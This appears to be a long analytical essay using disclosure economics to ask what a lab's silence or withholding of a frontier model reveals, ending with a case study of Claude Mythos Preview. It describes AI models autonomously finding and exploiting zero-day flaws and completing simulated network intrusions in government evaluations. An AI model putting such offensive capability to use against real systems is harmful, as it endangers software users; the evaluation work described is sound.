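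Both leading labs did this in 2026. Anthropic produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. A proof doesn't show how much of the work people did. But the best human mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no company could easily hire enough of them to settle hundreds of other problems in secret. The simplest explanation is that the models did most of the new work.

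Proofs like these rule out general weakness, because a model that is poor at most tasks can't produce a long, original argument in which every step holds. The model could still disappoint customers by writing dull prose, making careless mistakes in routine office work or costing too much to run. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra computing power when a model is used can raise its performance far beyond what its training alone would suggest. A lab might therefore spend a fortune on one famous problem and have nothing it could sell at a reasonable price. The lab also chooses which successes to publish, and outsiders seldom hear about the problems the model failed to solve.

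A proof doesn't show that the model behind it is dangerous. A model that can reason through a long proof may well be able to find flaws in software too, but the proof doesn't test that. It also doesn't show whether the model would help a criminal who asked or act against its instructions.

A major proof can still make it more likely that a withheld model is dangerous. In the invented example used earlier, labs withheld 38 models, of which 18 were weak, 8 dangerous and 12 ordinary. Suppose that one of the 38 produces a major proof, and that dangerous and ordinary models are equally likely to do so. The proof rules out the 18 weak models, so the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 21% to 40% (8 in 20), even though the proof doesn't show whether the model could cause harm. If dangerous models were twice as likely as ordinary ones to produce such a proof, the chance would be 57%. These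 percentages depend heavily on how often labs withhold ordinary models. If labs commonly do so for the commercial reasons that Field and colleagues heard in their interviews, the chance of danger is much lower.

Incidents are more direct evidence of danger, because a victim outside the lab can confirm them. Mills also attributed some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Unlike a theorem, such an incident shows that a model can cause harm before its maker has released it to anyone.

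### Labs with no product

Some labs have investors but nothing on sale. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. In April 2025, press reports put its valuation at $32 billion, though it had released no model.

This kind of silence is hard to interpret because the founders announced it before they could know how the research would go. They would have said nothing about products whether the work went well or badly, so investors could learn very little from the lack of a product in the first year or two.

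A lab also has more reason to stay silent when outsiders value it highly without a model. The threshold formula assumes that outsiders expect an average model, 0.5, from a lab with nothing to show. If they expect 0.8 because they admire the people in charge, the threshold at q = 0.25 rises from 0.33 to 0.47, because the lab has more to lose by showing investors a merely decent model. If they expect only 0.2 because an established lab has missed several launch dates, the threshold falls to 0.16, and the lab should publish almost anything it has.

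A lab's announced policy of silence becomes a less convincing explanation for its lack of results as time passes. A lab that has promised to sell nothing can still publish a proof, which would give away few secrets. Once other labs have shown that unreleased models can settle famous problems, investors can reasonably ask why a lab with billions of dollars has published nothing similar. The lab may be working on something that wouldn't show up in mathematical results, or it may be hiding its progress from rivals. But outsiders should give more weight than before to the possibility that it has no comparable model.

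A lab without sales also has to keep persuading investors to pay for its computers, and it can show them results in confidence. Outsiders then see only the valuation the investors agree to. A higher valuation in a new funding round suggests that the results impressed investors, unless they relied on the founders' reputation and never looked. A lower valuation suggests disappointment, though a general fall in the value of AI companies would also lower it.

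## When releasing a stronger model costs more

When a weak lab stays silent, observers can mistake it for a lab that has nothing to show or one that would lose too much by disclosing. If every lab would lose the same amount, the labs with the worst models have the least reason to disclose, so silence still points to weakness. If labs with the most capable models would lose far more, some silent labs may have the best models in the industry.

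### A fixed cost

Bertomeu and colleagues trace the fixed disclosure cost to papers by Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates Verrecchia's model and suggests that the most important cost may be hiring an auditor to make a disclosure believable. An AI lab would face a similar cost if it paid an independent group to test its model and publish the score.

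Suppose that every lab has a model whose quality x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that disclosure costs c, measured on the same scale. Let s be outsiders' estimate of the quality of a silent lab's model. A lab gets x − c by disclosing and s by staying silent, so it discloses only if x is at least s + c. The silent labs' models therefore range in quality from 0 to s + c, with an average of (s + c)/2. Outsiders' estimate has to match that average, so s = c.

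With a cost of 0.1, outsiders value a silent lab at 0.1, and the disclosure threshold is 0.2. A lab with a model worth 0.15 would be left with 0.05 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, while a lab with a model worth 0.3 discloses and keeps 0.2. If the cost rises to 0.3, every lab with a model below 0.6 stays silent. At 0.5, nobody discloses and outsiders learn nothing. At any cost below 0.5, every silent lab has a worse model than every lab that discloses.

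### Costs that don't stop unraveling

In Bertomeu and colleagues' theoretical model, full disclosure remains possible even when disclosing has a cost, as long as no lab would end up worse off by disclosing than if everyone thought its AI model was the worst of all. A fixed cost of 0.1 fails this test, because a lab with an AI model worth 0.05 would get −0.05 by disclosing and 0 if everyone thought its model was the worst.

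Silence still reveals the worst lab when the loss from disclosure is proportional to model quality, even though the best lab then loses the most. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a lab that discloses a model of quality x loses 40% of that value, keeping 0.6x. If outsiders valued a silent lab at 0.3, every lab below 0.5 would stay silent, but the average quality of those labs is only 0.25. Outsiders would lower their estimate, more labs would disclose, and the process would continue until the estimate reached zero.

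At 60%, even the best lab would keep only 0.4, less than the 0.5 it gets if all labs are silent and outsiders assume an average model. No lab then gains by disclosing, so silence is an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because if outsiders assume the worst about silence, every lab would rather keep 40% of its model's value than get nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the silent equilibrium is more plausible, because silent labs could ask outsiders to interpret their silence more generously, and the labs that would benefit from the request are exactly the ones whose average quality justifies it.

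Even with a fixed cost of disclosure, every lab may disclose if very bad outcomes are common enough. In one of the paper's examples, labs below any low quality threshold are on average one unit worse than the threshold. A lab at the threshold would pay up to one unit to avoid being grouped with them, so no lab stays silent if disclosure costs less than that. If large training runs sometimes fail disastrously, a lab with a merely poor model has a similar reason to pay for a test.

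Outsiders seldom know how much disclosure would cost a particular lab. Suppose it costs half the labs nothing and the other half 0.2, regardless of the quality of their models. The average cost is still 0.1, but outsiders' estimate of a silent lab's quality rises to 0.14, and the share of silent labs rises from 20% to 24%. A lab with a model of quality 0.3 now discloses if its cost is zero and stays silent if its cost is 0.2. If it stays silent, outsiders can't distinguish it from a lab with a much worse model, although they can still infer that any silent lab is in roughly the bottom 35%.

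Bertomeu and colleagues estimated these hidden costs from 19,060 annual observations of whether companies forecast their earnings. The average cost was equivalent to about 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, but costs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 4. Those figures assume that a company's cost is unrelated to how good its news is. Without that assumption, the data rule out only a clear tendency for better news to be less costly to disclose. The cost could still rise with better news or be unrelated to it. This large dataset on ordinary companies therefore can't settle whether the cost rises with quality, which is the key question for frontier models.

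### When the best models are too costly to release

Suppose a lab can prove its model's quality only by releasing it. Release costs nothing for 90% of models, but the most capable 10% are dangerous, and releasing one would cost its lab at least 1. Even a perfect model is worth only 1, so labs never release these dangerous models.

Some weak labs will join them in silence. The dangerous models lie between 0.9 and 1, with an average of 0.95. A lab with a safe model releases it if its quality is above s. The silent labs are therefore the dangerous tenth and a fraction s at the bottom, whose average quality is s/2. Outsiders' estimate must equal the average of both groups:

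s = (s × s/2 + 0.1 × 0.95) / (s + 0.1).

Multiplying out gives s² + 0.2s − 0.19 = 0, and the solution is s = √0.2 − 0.1, or about 0.347. Of 1,000 labs, about 447 are silent, of which 100 have a dangerous model and 347 a weak one. An outsider who sees a silent lab should therefore raise the estimated chance that it has a dangerous model from 10% to about 22%, but a weak model is still more likely, at about 78%.

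Without dangerous models, unraveling would be complete and a silent lab would be valued at zero. Because dangerous models exist, a lab with a worthless model is valued at 0.347 if it stays silent. Silence hides a worthless model better as dangerous models become more common.

| Share of models too dangerous to release | Outsiders' estimate of a silent lab | Share of silent labs with a dangerous model |
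|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 22% |
| 30% | 0.47 | 39% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% |

In this example, danger never becomes a better explanation for silence than weakness. As more models are dangerous, silence reflects less badly on a lab, so more weak labs stay silent too. When 50% of models are dangerous, every lab is silent, and silence carries no information.

Silence is stronger evidence of danger when outsiders give a lab less credit for a model it can't release. The calculation assumes that they value a withheld dangerous model at its full quality, but investors might not if the lab can't sell it. If outsiders valued such a model at 0.5, they would value a silent lab at 0.23, fewer weak labs would hide, and 30% of silent labs would have a dangerous model. If they gave no credit for it, weak labs would gain nothing by hiding, and every silent lab would have a dangerous model.

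Silence can point to a highly capable model, and so to the dangers that come with capability, only if release cost rises faster than the reward for capability over at least part of the range. If one lab releases a modest model while another withholds a better one, the first must gain more from release than from silence, and the second must gain less. Both would get the same estimate by staying silent, so the better model's extra release cost must exceed its extra reward. The 40% cost fails this condition because each additional 0.1 of quality adds only 0.04 to the cost. The dangerous-tenth example meets it because the cost jumps from 0 to at least 1 at a quality of 0.9.

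### Impressing investors without alarming regulators

So far the release cost has been a given number, but part of it may come from how someone reacts to the release. In Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Suijs restates, a company faces investors and an opponent, such as a competitor. Investors pay more for a better company. The opponent harms the company if it believes the company's value is above a threshold.

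The opponent could equally be a regulator that restricts any lab it believes has a model of 0.7 or better. Suppose the restriction costs the lab 0.5 and disclosure is otherwise free. One equilibrium works like this:

- Labs below 0.4 stay silent because their results are poor.
- Labs between 0.4 and 0.7 disclose, since their models are decent and don't trigger a restriction.
- Labs between 0.7 and 0.9 stay silent, because disclosure would leave them with less than 0.4 after the restriction.
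- Labs above 0.9 disclose and accept the restriction, because investors pay enough to make up for it.

Of 100 labs, 60 are silent, and their models' average quality is 0.4. The regulator leaves them alone because that average is below the trigger. The strong labs among them depend on weak labs also being silent, since a regulator that knew only strong labs were silent would restrict them all. The regulator learns very little from silence, because 30 of the 100 labs have models above the trigger, as do 20 of the 60 silent ones, so silence raises the chance of a dangerous model only from 30% to 33%. The most capable models are also the ones that outsiders hear about, whereas in the earlier example labs always withheld them.

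Full disclosure is another equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model. It holds if outsiders respond to silence by believing whatever would hurt the lab most. They would assume the model is worthless if the restriction is mild, or just good enough to trigger the restriction if it is severe.

Suijs adds a fixed cost of disclosure to Wagenhofer's model and finds equilibria in which silence does mean danger. If the trigger stays at 0.7, the restriction costs 1 and an outside test costs 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which only labs between 0.7 and 0.9 are silent, and the regulator restricts them. Labs below 0.7 pay for the test to show they are harmless. Labs above 0.9 pay for it to impress investors, although the regulator restricts them too. Labs in between can't avoid the restriction, and their scores are too low to justify the cost of the test. This equilibrium requires a regulator that restricts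 silent labs and a cheap way for a weak lab to prove that its model is weak. The federal vetting that the United States set up in 2026 was voluntary, so a silent lab faced no automatic restriction.

Other economists replaced the opponent with a potential competitor. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models a company deciding what to disclose when another might enter its market. *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types* (Feltham and Xie, 1992) extends that model to a continuous range of possible news and allows the entrant to have private information too. In this version, managers want to tell investors good news and competitors bad news, but every announcement reaches both, so they sometimes withhold good news and sometimes bad.

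Orhun (2011), in *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor*, shows that when a company worries only about a potential entrant, the only equilibrium reveals everything. The company whose market is most attractive to an entrant stays silent, and all the others disclose to avoid being mistaken for it. Once the company also needs outside finance, as frontier labs do in large amounts, full disclosure is no longer the only equilibrium.

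In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) studied how a company chooses to raise money when a competitor can also see the choice. They found that the reasonable equilibria maximize the company's expected gross profit before it learns whether it is strong or weak. These equilibria often involve pooling, where strong and weak companies raise money in the same way. This may happen if revealing which companies are strong would provoke competitors into reactions that reduce profits. For AI, this suggests looking beyond what labs publish. If every lab limits access to its new models for the first month, outsiders can't tell from the limit which models are dangerous.

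### When no assumption about silence works

The theory of unraveling depends on outsiders being able to assume something unfavorable about a silent party. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) shows when they can. For any vague statement, including silence, outsiders list everyone who could have made it and look for a "worst case type", one that nobody else on the list would want to be mistaken for. If outsiders always assume that the speaker is of this type, nobody gains by being vague. Full disclosure is then possible, provided that everyone can prove what they are.

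Among Grossman's apple sellers, the worst case type is the seller with the fewest apples. Wagenhofer's model also has a worst case type, because a company's payoff depends only on what others believe about it. All companies therefore rank the possible beliefs in the same order and have the same least preferred belief.

A lab facing both investors and regulators may have no worst case type, because being thought strong can affect a weak lab and a strong one differently. Suppose investors would put $10 billion into any lab they believed had a dangerously strong model, and regulators would limit what that lab could sell. The limits would cost a weak lab only $1 billion, because it has little to sell, but would cost a strong lab $30 billion in sales.

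| Lab's actual model | Gain if outsiders think it weak | Gain if outsiders think it strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | $0 | $9 billion |
| Strong | $0 | −$20 billion |

The weak lab wants to seem strong to outsiders, and the strong lab wants to seem weak. If outsiders take silence as a sign of strength, the weak lab stays silent. If they take it as a sign of weakness, the strong lab does. If they are unsure, both labs prefer silence to revealing the truth. No interpretation of silence gives both labs a reason to disclose, so both stay silent and outsiders keep their prior beliefs.

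The example is extreme, since investors would probably hesitate to fund a lab whose product regulators were about to restrict. A regulator could also inspect the weak lab's model, find it harmless and say so publicly, which would end the pretence. But the conflict is common. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018), in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, describe a phone maker that has privately decided whether to enter the tablet market. If it plans to enter, it wants its rival to think it won't, so that the rival doesn't prepare. If it plans to stay out, it wants the rival to waste money preparing. An AI lab deciding whether to begin a huge training run is in much the same position.

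Hagenbach and Perez-Richet also ran an experiment in which participants held two coloured cards and could show both, one or neither to another player, who tried to guess what they had. Full disclosure accounted for more than 80% of the behaviour when the incentives were simple and had no such cycles, but for little of it when the incentives formed a cycle, even in games where full disclosure was an equilibrium. In games with cycles, the guessers did worse, and the players with a reason to pretend tended to do better.

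Outsiders may struggle to interpret silence even when there is a worst case type. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies informed parties who never strictly gain by revealing themselves completely. If every message also has a worst case type, the paper finds an equilibrium close to any outcome the informed party could have reached by committing in advance to a rule about what to reveal. Silence can then have many meanings in theory, and outsiders have to learn from experience which one the labs and their audiences have settled on.

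### Which costs really rise with capability

Running a model for the public is expensive, but the cost depends more on the model's size than on how good it is, and Behemoth was huge. Customers also pay to use models.

Help to rivals is more likely to increase with capability, because competitors learn more by studying or imitating a better model. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, drop the fixed cost of Verrecchia's original model and assume that disclosure costs more when a company knows more that outsiders don't, as a lab far ahead of its rivals would. But in *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, a working paper, revealing a large innovation both lets a competitor copy some of it and discourages the competitor by showing how efficient the innovator has become. If the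 discouragement outweighs the copying, a lab with an excellent model has a reason to reveal it. The balance also depends on how companies compete. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, compares competition over quantities with competition over prices.

The motive Field and colleagues heard most often for withholding a lab's best model was to keep it from rivals. A lab with that motive may not have a dangerous model. Suppose only half of the top tenth in the earlier example are dangerous, and labs withhold the other half for commercial reasons. Then 22% of silent labs still have an outstanding model, but only 11% have a dangerous one.

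Government action is a clearer case of a penalty that falls on capable models. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resembles Wagenhofer's trigger more than a penalty that rises smoothly. It came after Anthropic had released the models, so a lab considering its next release has to guess where the trigger is.

Misuse is the drawback of release most closely tied to danger. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) explains why a lab may not be able to remove it with better safeguards. The paper models an AI that advises a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests and can't tell which of them is asking. In this model, the best attack is hard to work out from scratch but much easier for someone who knows the best defence. Advice good enough to give every defender the best strategy is therefore good enough to do the same for every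 attacker.

A smaller example from the same paper shows what the defender loses. A treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one, splitting the treasure if both find it. The defender gets three-quarters of the treasure on average if the AI tells only the defender where to look, but half if it tells both players, the same as with no advice.

General release is like giving advice to everyone. Releasing a model only to known defenders avoids the problem if the lab has chosen its partners well, which is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. Real security is less bleak than the theoretical model, since a company that learns of a flaw first can fix it before anyone attacks, and Mattsson and colleagues don't think the two sides' interests are so completely opposed in most real conflicts. Their result also depends on the attacker needing help. If attackers can already find the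 best attack alone or with another public model, the new model's advice does no additional harm. The added harm from misuse therefore depends on how far the new model is ahead of what attackers already have.

Competition can break the link between capability and release cost, because a lab's release adds less harm if a rival would cause much of it anyway. Suppose a dangerous model would do harm worth 2 on the quality scale, and its lab counts half of any harm to others as its own loss. The release cost is 1, and the lab withholds the model. Now suppose a rival is about to release something similar, so that 60% of the harm would happen anyway. The lab's release would add harm worth only 0.8, of which it counts 0.4. Releasing a model from the top tenth then leaves the lab with at least 0.5, more than the 0.347 it gets from silence, so it releases. If every lab reasons this way, nobody withholds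 dangerous models, so weak labs can no longer pass for labs that do, and silence again indicates a weak model.

Indifference to harm has the same effect. A lab that counts only a tenth of the harm counts it as 0.2 and releases the model even without a rival. Liability could make such a lab more careful, but only up to the amount the company can pay. Very large harms can still deter a fairly selfish lab, since it would count a harm of 20 as 2. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of danger when the lab has shown that it cares about harm to others and no rival is close behind.

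Danger may also have little to do with capability, as when a mediocre model has poor safeguards. Suppose a tenth of models are dangerous, labs never release them, and they are spread evenly across the range of quality. The calculation is then the same as in Dye's model with a 10% chance that a lab has nothing to show. Outsiders value a silent lab at 0.24, and about 32% of silent labs have a dangerous model, compared with 22% when the dangerous models are all at the top. Being mistaken for a lab with a dangerous model does less for a weak lab's reputation when those models are only average in quality overall, so fewer weak labs stay silent.

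## What makes a claim of danger believable

In the earlier example, about 22% of silent labs had a dangerous model and the rest had a weak one. A lab with a dangerous model may want outsiders to know this and announce that its model is too dangerous to release, but a lab with a weak model can make the same announcement. Outsiders therefore need evidence that would be hard for a lab with a weak model to produce.

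### Why withholding is cheap to imitate

An action is a good signal of quality if strong parties can take it more easily than weak ones. Michael Spence's classic example from the 1970s was education. If able people find studying easier, a degree can show employers who is able, even if the course taught nothing useful.

Withholding a better model costs a lab more, because the main cost is lost revenue. Suppose a strong model would bring in $10 billion in its first year and a weak one $500 million, and that investors would put an extra $2 billion into a lab they believed had a dangerous model. The weak lab gains $1.5 billion by withholding its model and calling it dangerous. The strong lab loses $8 billion by doing the same, so it withholds only if releasing the model would cost it more than $8 billion in other ways. Meta could have used danger as an excuse for withholding Llama 4 Behemoth,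 but it never did.

The gap between a strong lab and a weak one narrows when computers are scarce, because a strong lab that keeps its model in-house can use the machines for its own research. Zvi's *Claude Mythos*, a review of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an internal survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated their productivity gain at roughly fourfold. A weak model would help a lab's researchers much less.

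A weak lab also has to keep up the pretence that its model is dangerous. Investors will eventually ask to see the model, and a lab with public shareholders takes a legal risk by misleading them. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study managers who risk lawsuits if they hide bad news. One of their examples is Toyota, which paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into how it handled cars that accelerated unintentionally. A listed lab that described a failed model as too dangerous to sell would be hiding similar bad news. But lawsuits take years, and "too dangerous" is vague and so hard to disprove in court.

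### When strong parties hold back good news

Some economic models reach the opposite result, with the strongest parties holding back. Teoh and Hwang (1991), in *Nondisclosure and Adverse Disclosure as Signals of Firm Value*, distinguish a company's news, which it can prove, from its underlying quality, which it can't. In one equilibrium, high-quality companies withhold good news and disclose bad news, while low-quality companies do the reverse. This works because the good news will come out anyway from another source, as Feltovich, Harbaugh and To explain in *Too cool for school?* (2002). A high-quality company can tolerate looking bad in the meantime, while a low-quality one is under more pressure to prove itself at once.

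Feltovich and colleagues call their version "countersignalling". Their example is a job applicant deciding whether to mention good school grades. Applicants have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 or 900 to an employer. Only medium and high applicants have good grades. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises high applicants, praises medium ones half the time and never praises low ones.

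Suppose the interviewer assumes that only medium applicants mention their grades. The interviewer then values a high applicant at 700 if they mention their grades and at 900 if they keep quiet, since high applicants get a good reference. A medium applicant who mentions grades is valued at 700. Keeping quiet would bring 900 with a good reference and 400 with a bad one, an average of 650. Medium applicants therefore mention their grades and high applicants don't. Low applicants also keep quiet, provided that the penalty for lying about their grades is at least 300.

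The high applicants' modesty depends on a reliable reference. If the boss is wrong about high and low applicants a quarter of the time, a high applicant expects 712.5 from keeping quiet, barely more than the 700 from mentioning the grades. If the boss is wrong 30% of the time, the figure drops to 690 and the high applicant should mention the grades. In a 1995 experiment, the same researchers had people play one game with this kind of extra information and one without it. Play began almost identically in both, but high types learned to hold back in the game with the extra information and almost never did so in the other.

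Sharing good news can make someone look worse, even when sharing it is free. For *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2018) checked whether economics lecturers with doctorates used titles such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 did, compared with 33 of 121 at less prestigious ones. Harbaugh and To show that everyone may withhold good news if the standard for it is easy to meet or the audience already expects a lot. In their main example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, a certificate proves that someone is above a given standard, and the audience has some private information. If the standard is 0.4, someone who just meets it is valued at 0.47 without showing the certificate. Showing it could lower that to 0.4, because the audience may assume that only the weakest holders show it. Once the standard is above 0.5, people who just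 meet it do better by showing the certificate, so it is no longer the case that everyone withholds it.

A strong lab therefore gains by holding back only if outsiders have a separate source of information that usually favours strong labs, and expect strong labs to be modest. The available tests must also be easy or coarse. A leading lab might well leave an old benchmark out of its announcement because every competitor passes it. But the hardest tests for frontier models give finely graded scores, and Harbaugh and To find that everyone discloses their results on difficult tests of this kind. A lab that announces a model too powerful to release also isn't being modest. The theory fits a quiet lab with famous founders, such as Safe Superintelligence, much better. Even there, it would show at most that the lab is strong, since none of these theoretical models includes a party whose product is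 harmful.

When companies are unsure how their audience will react, both the best and the worst can stay silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes a company that doesn't know whether its investors prefer steady or volatile cash flows. Disclosure is riskiest for companies at either extreme, because the price they get depends so much on who is buying. A lab that can't predict whether investors or regulators will react more strongly is in a similar position, so its silence could mean it is at either extreme.

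### Calculating the odds of danger

Outsiders can combine what they already believe with new evidence by using odds. The odds of danger are the chance that a model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is weak. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of the evidence if it is weak).

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose an outside group tests whether a withheld model can break into a practice computer network. If dangerous models pass 80% of the time and weak ones 5%, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 16. A 22% chance of danger corresponds to odds of 22 to 78, or 0.28. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of about 4.5, which is a chance of about 82%. Counting the 447 silent labs in the earlier example gives the same answer. About 80 of the 100 labs with dangerous models pass, as do about 17 of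 the 347 with weak models, so about 80 of the 97 that pass have a dangerous model. If a model fails the test, the chance of danger falls to about 6%.

An announcement that a model is dangerous is much weaker evidence. If labs with weak models are as likely to make it as labs with dangerous ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 22%.

A lab can also weaken a good test by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it takes ten separate tests like the one above and reports only a pass. A weak model has a 40% chance of passing at least one by luck, and a dangerous model is almost certain to pass at least one. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to about 2.5, so the chance of danger rises only to 41%. Outsiders should therefore want to know how many tests a lab took, or to get results from testers who publish everything they find.

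A pass, like a mathematical proof, may show only that a model isn't weak. The example leaves out strong but harmless models, which may pass nearly as often as dangerous ones.

### What a lab can offer as evidence

| Evidence | What a weak lab would need to fake it | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | A careless or dependent tester | Whether the results carry over to real targets |
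| Checkable outputs | Skilled people working in secret | How often the model fails |
| Partner access | Many partners willing to praise a poor model | Whether partners gain from praising it |
| Binding commitments | Willingness to pay the penalty | Whether the lab is right about the danger |

Software flaws are checkable outputs, because the people who maintain the software can confirm that a flaw is real. But they are harder to publish than mathematical proofs, because a lab can't safely release the details of a serious flaw until the maintainers have fixed it. In the meantime, the lab can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its report. Outsiders can't read the report until the lab releases it, but they can then use the fingerprint to verify that the lab had the finding on the earlier date.

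Partners can try the model on their own systems, and a lab can't easily control what fifty separate organisations conclude. But partners with early access to a valuable tool have a reason to stay on good terms with its maker.

Commitments are useful when outsiders doubt a lab's motives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how a government could reassure its adversaries that it would not misuse powerful AI. One method is "tying hands", or arranging to lose something if it later breaks its word. A lab could promise not to release a model until a named outside body confirmed that certain conditions had been met, and agree to pay a large penalty if it released the model sooner. Two of the difficulties the paper describes also apply to labs. The penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise, so a $1 billion penalty would not deter a lab that stood to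 gain $8 billion. The people in charge may also be replaced or change their minds.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The system card gave the model's skill in cybersecurity as the main reason. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because this skill helps both defenders and attackers, Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work.

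Anthropic's claim of danger was fairly narrow, and a company that only wanted to frighten people could have claimed much more. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low in the areas covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks. It believed the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was very uncertain about this. It also described the model as its best-behaved so far by nearly every measure.

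Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. This makes the decision look more sincere, since the company gave up sales that its own rules allowed. But with no commitment to withhold the model, Anthropic could release it whenever it liked, and outsiders had no published condition for judging the timing. Zvi thought the decision was wise but found it alarming that the policy had failed to flag a danger this large.

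The best early evidence from outside the company came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a harder test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

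The model got stuck in a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The public knew the two versions AISI tested as one model, so a test result is evidence only about the version tested.

These results are close to the outside test in the odds calculation. Since no earlier model had finished either simulation, a weak model would have been very unlikely to do so. The results are weaker evidence of how much harm a release would cause. The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but AISI couldn't say whether well-defended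 ones were at risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview, and its release caused no obvious disaster.

The partner programme, Project Glasswing, produced far more findings than outsiders could check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, faster than people could verify and fix them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. This expansion suggests that the first partners found the model useful, though Anthropic gave up little by inviting more.

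In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release details. Anthropic's explanation for the first complaint was that patching takes longer than finding, but with so few flaws patched, outsiders could confirm only a small part of the total. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and the disclosure dates it gave didn't match the dates the flaws appeared in the ledger. VulnCheck still considered AI tools such as Claude very valuable for finding flaws, but Anthropic's poor records make it hard to tell how much of the total to believe.

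### The sceptics' case

Some of the strongest criticism came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models that anyone can use the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models he tried spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Most failed on a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, but one small model worked out the whole problem. If ordinary models can find the same flaws, the flaws are weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is special. In the odds calculation, raising the weak models' pass rate from 5% to 50% lowers the test's likelihood ratio from 16 to 1.6.

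Fort had made the task much easier, however, by picking out the right piece of code beforehand, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it among everything else. When Fort gave six of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one recognised in every trial that the flaw was gone, and three reported the flaw every time. A tool like that would overwhelm its users with false alarms. The small models also failed to reproduce the cleverest part of Mythos Preview's FreeBSD attack, in which it split its code across 15 requests because the flaw let through only a little at a time. Fort acknowledged these limits but argued that a well-designed system can direct cheap models to the right code and filter out their mistakes, and that many cheap models searching everywhere may find more flaws than one expensive model. If he is right, attackers could build such a system too, and withholding Mythos Preview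 would prevent less harm than Anthropic suggested.

Other sceptics suspected that Anthropic simply lacked the computers to serve everyone, and its prices give them some support. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5, the version that went on general sale nine weeks later, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than partners paid for Mythos Preview. A drop that large could mean that Anthropic's costs had fallen or its shortage had eased. But a lab short of computers can ration access by price. It doesn't need to restrict partners to security work, and it would be unlikely to give away $100 million of usage.

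The cost of running the model also affects how dangerous it is. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulations. At the partners' prices, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. That price would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal gang that expects a large ransom.

The third objection is that frightening people is good advertising. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described the pattern as "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the announcement. Rivals noticed the publicity. Within about a week, Schneier reported in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* that OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it also considered too dangerous for the general public. Schneier compared Anthropic's published examples to a highlight reel, because the company hadn't said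 how often the model raised false alarms. At that point he still took the decision to withhold the model as evidence of seriousness, but the evidence is slight because a weak lab can easily withhold a model too.

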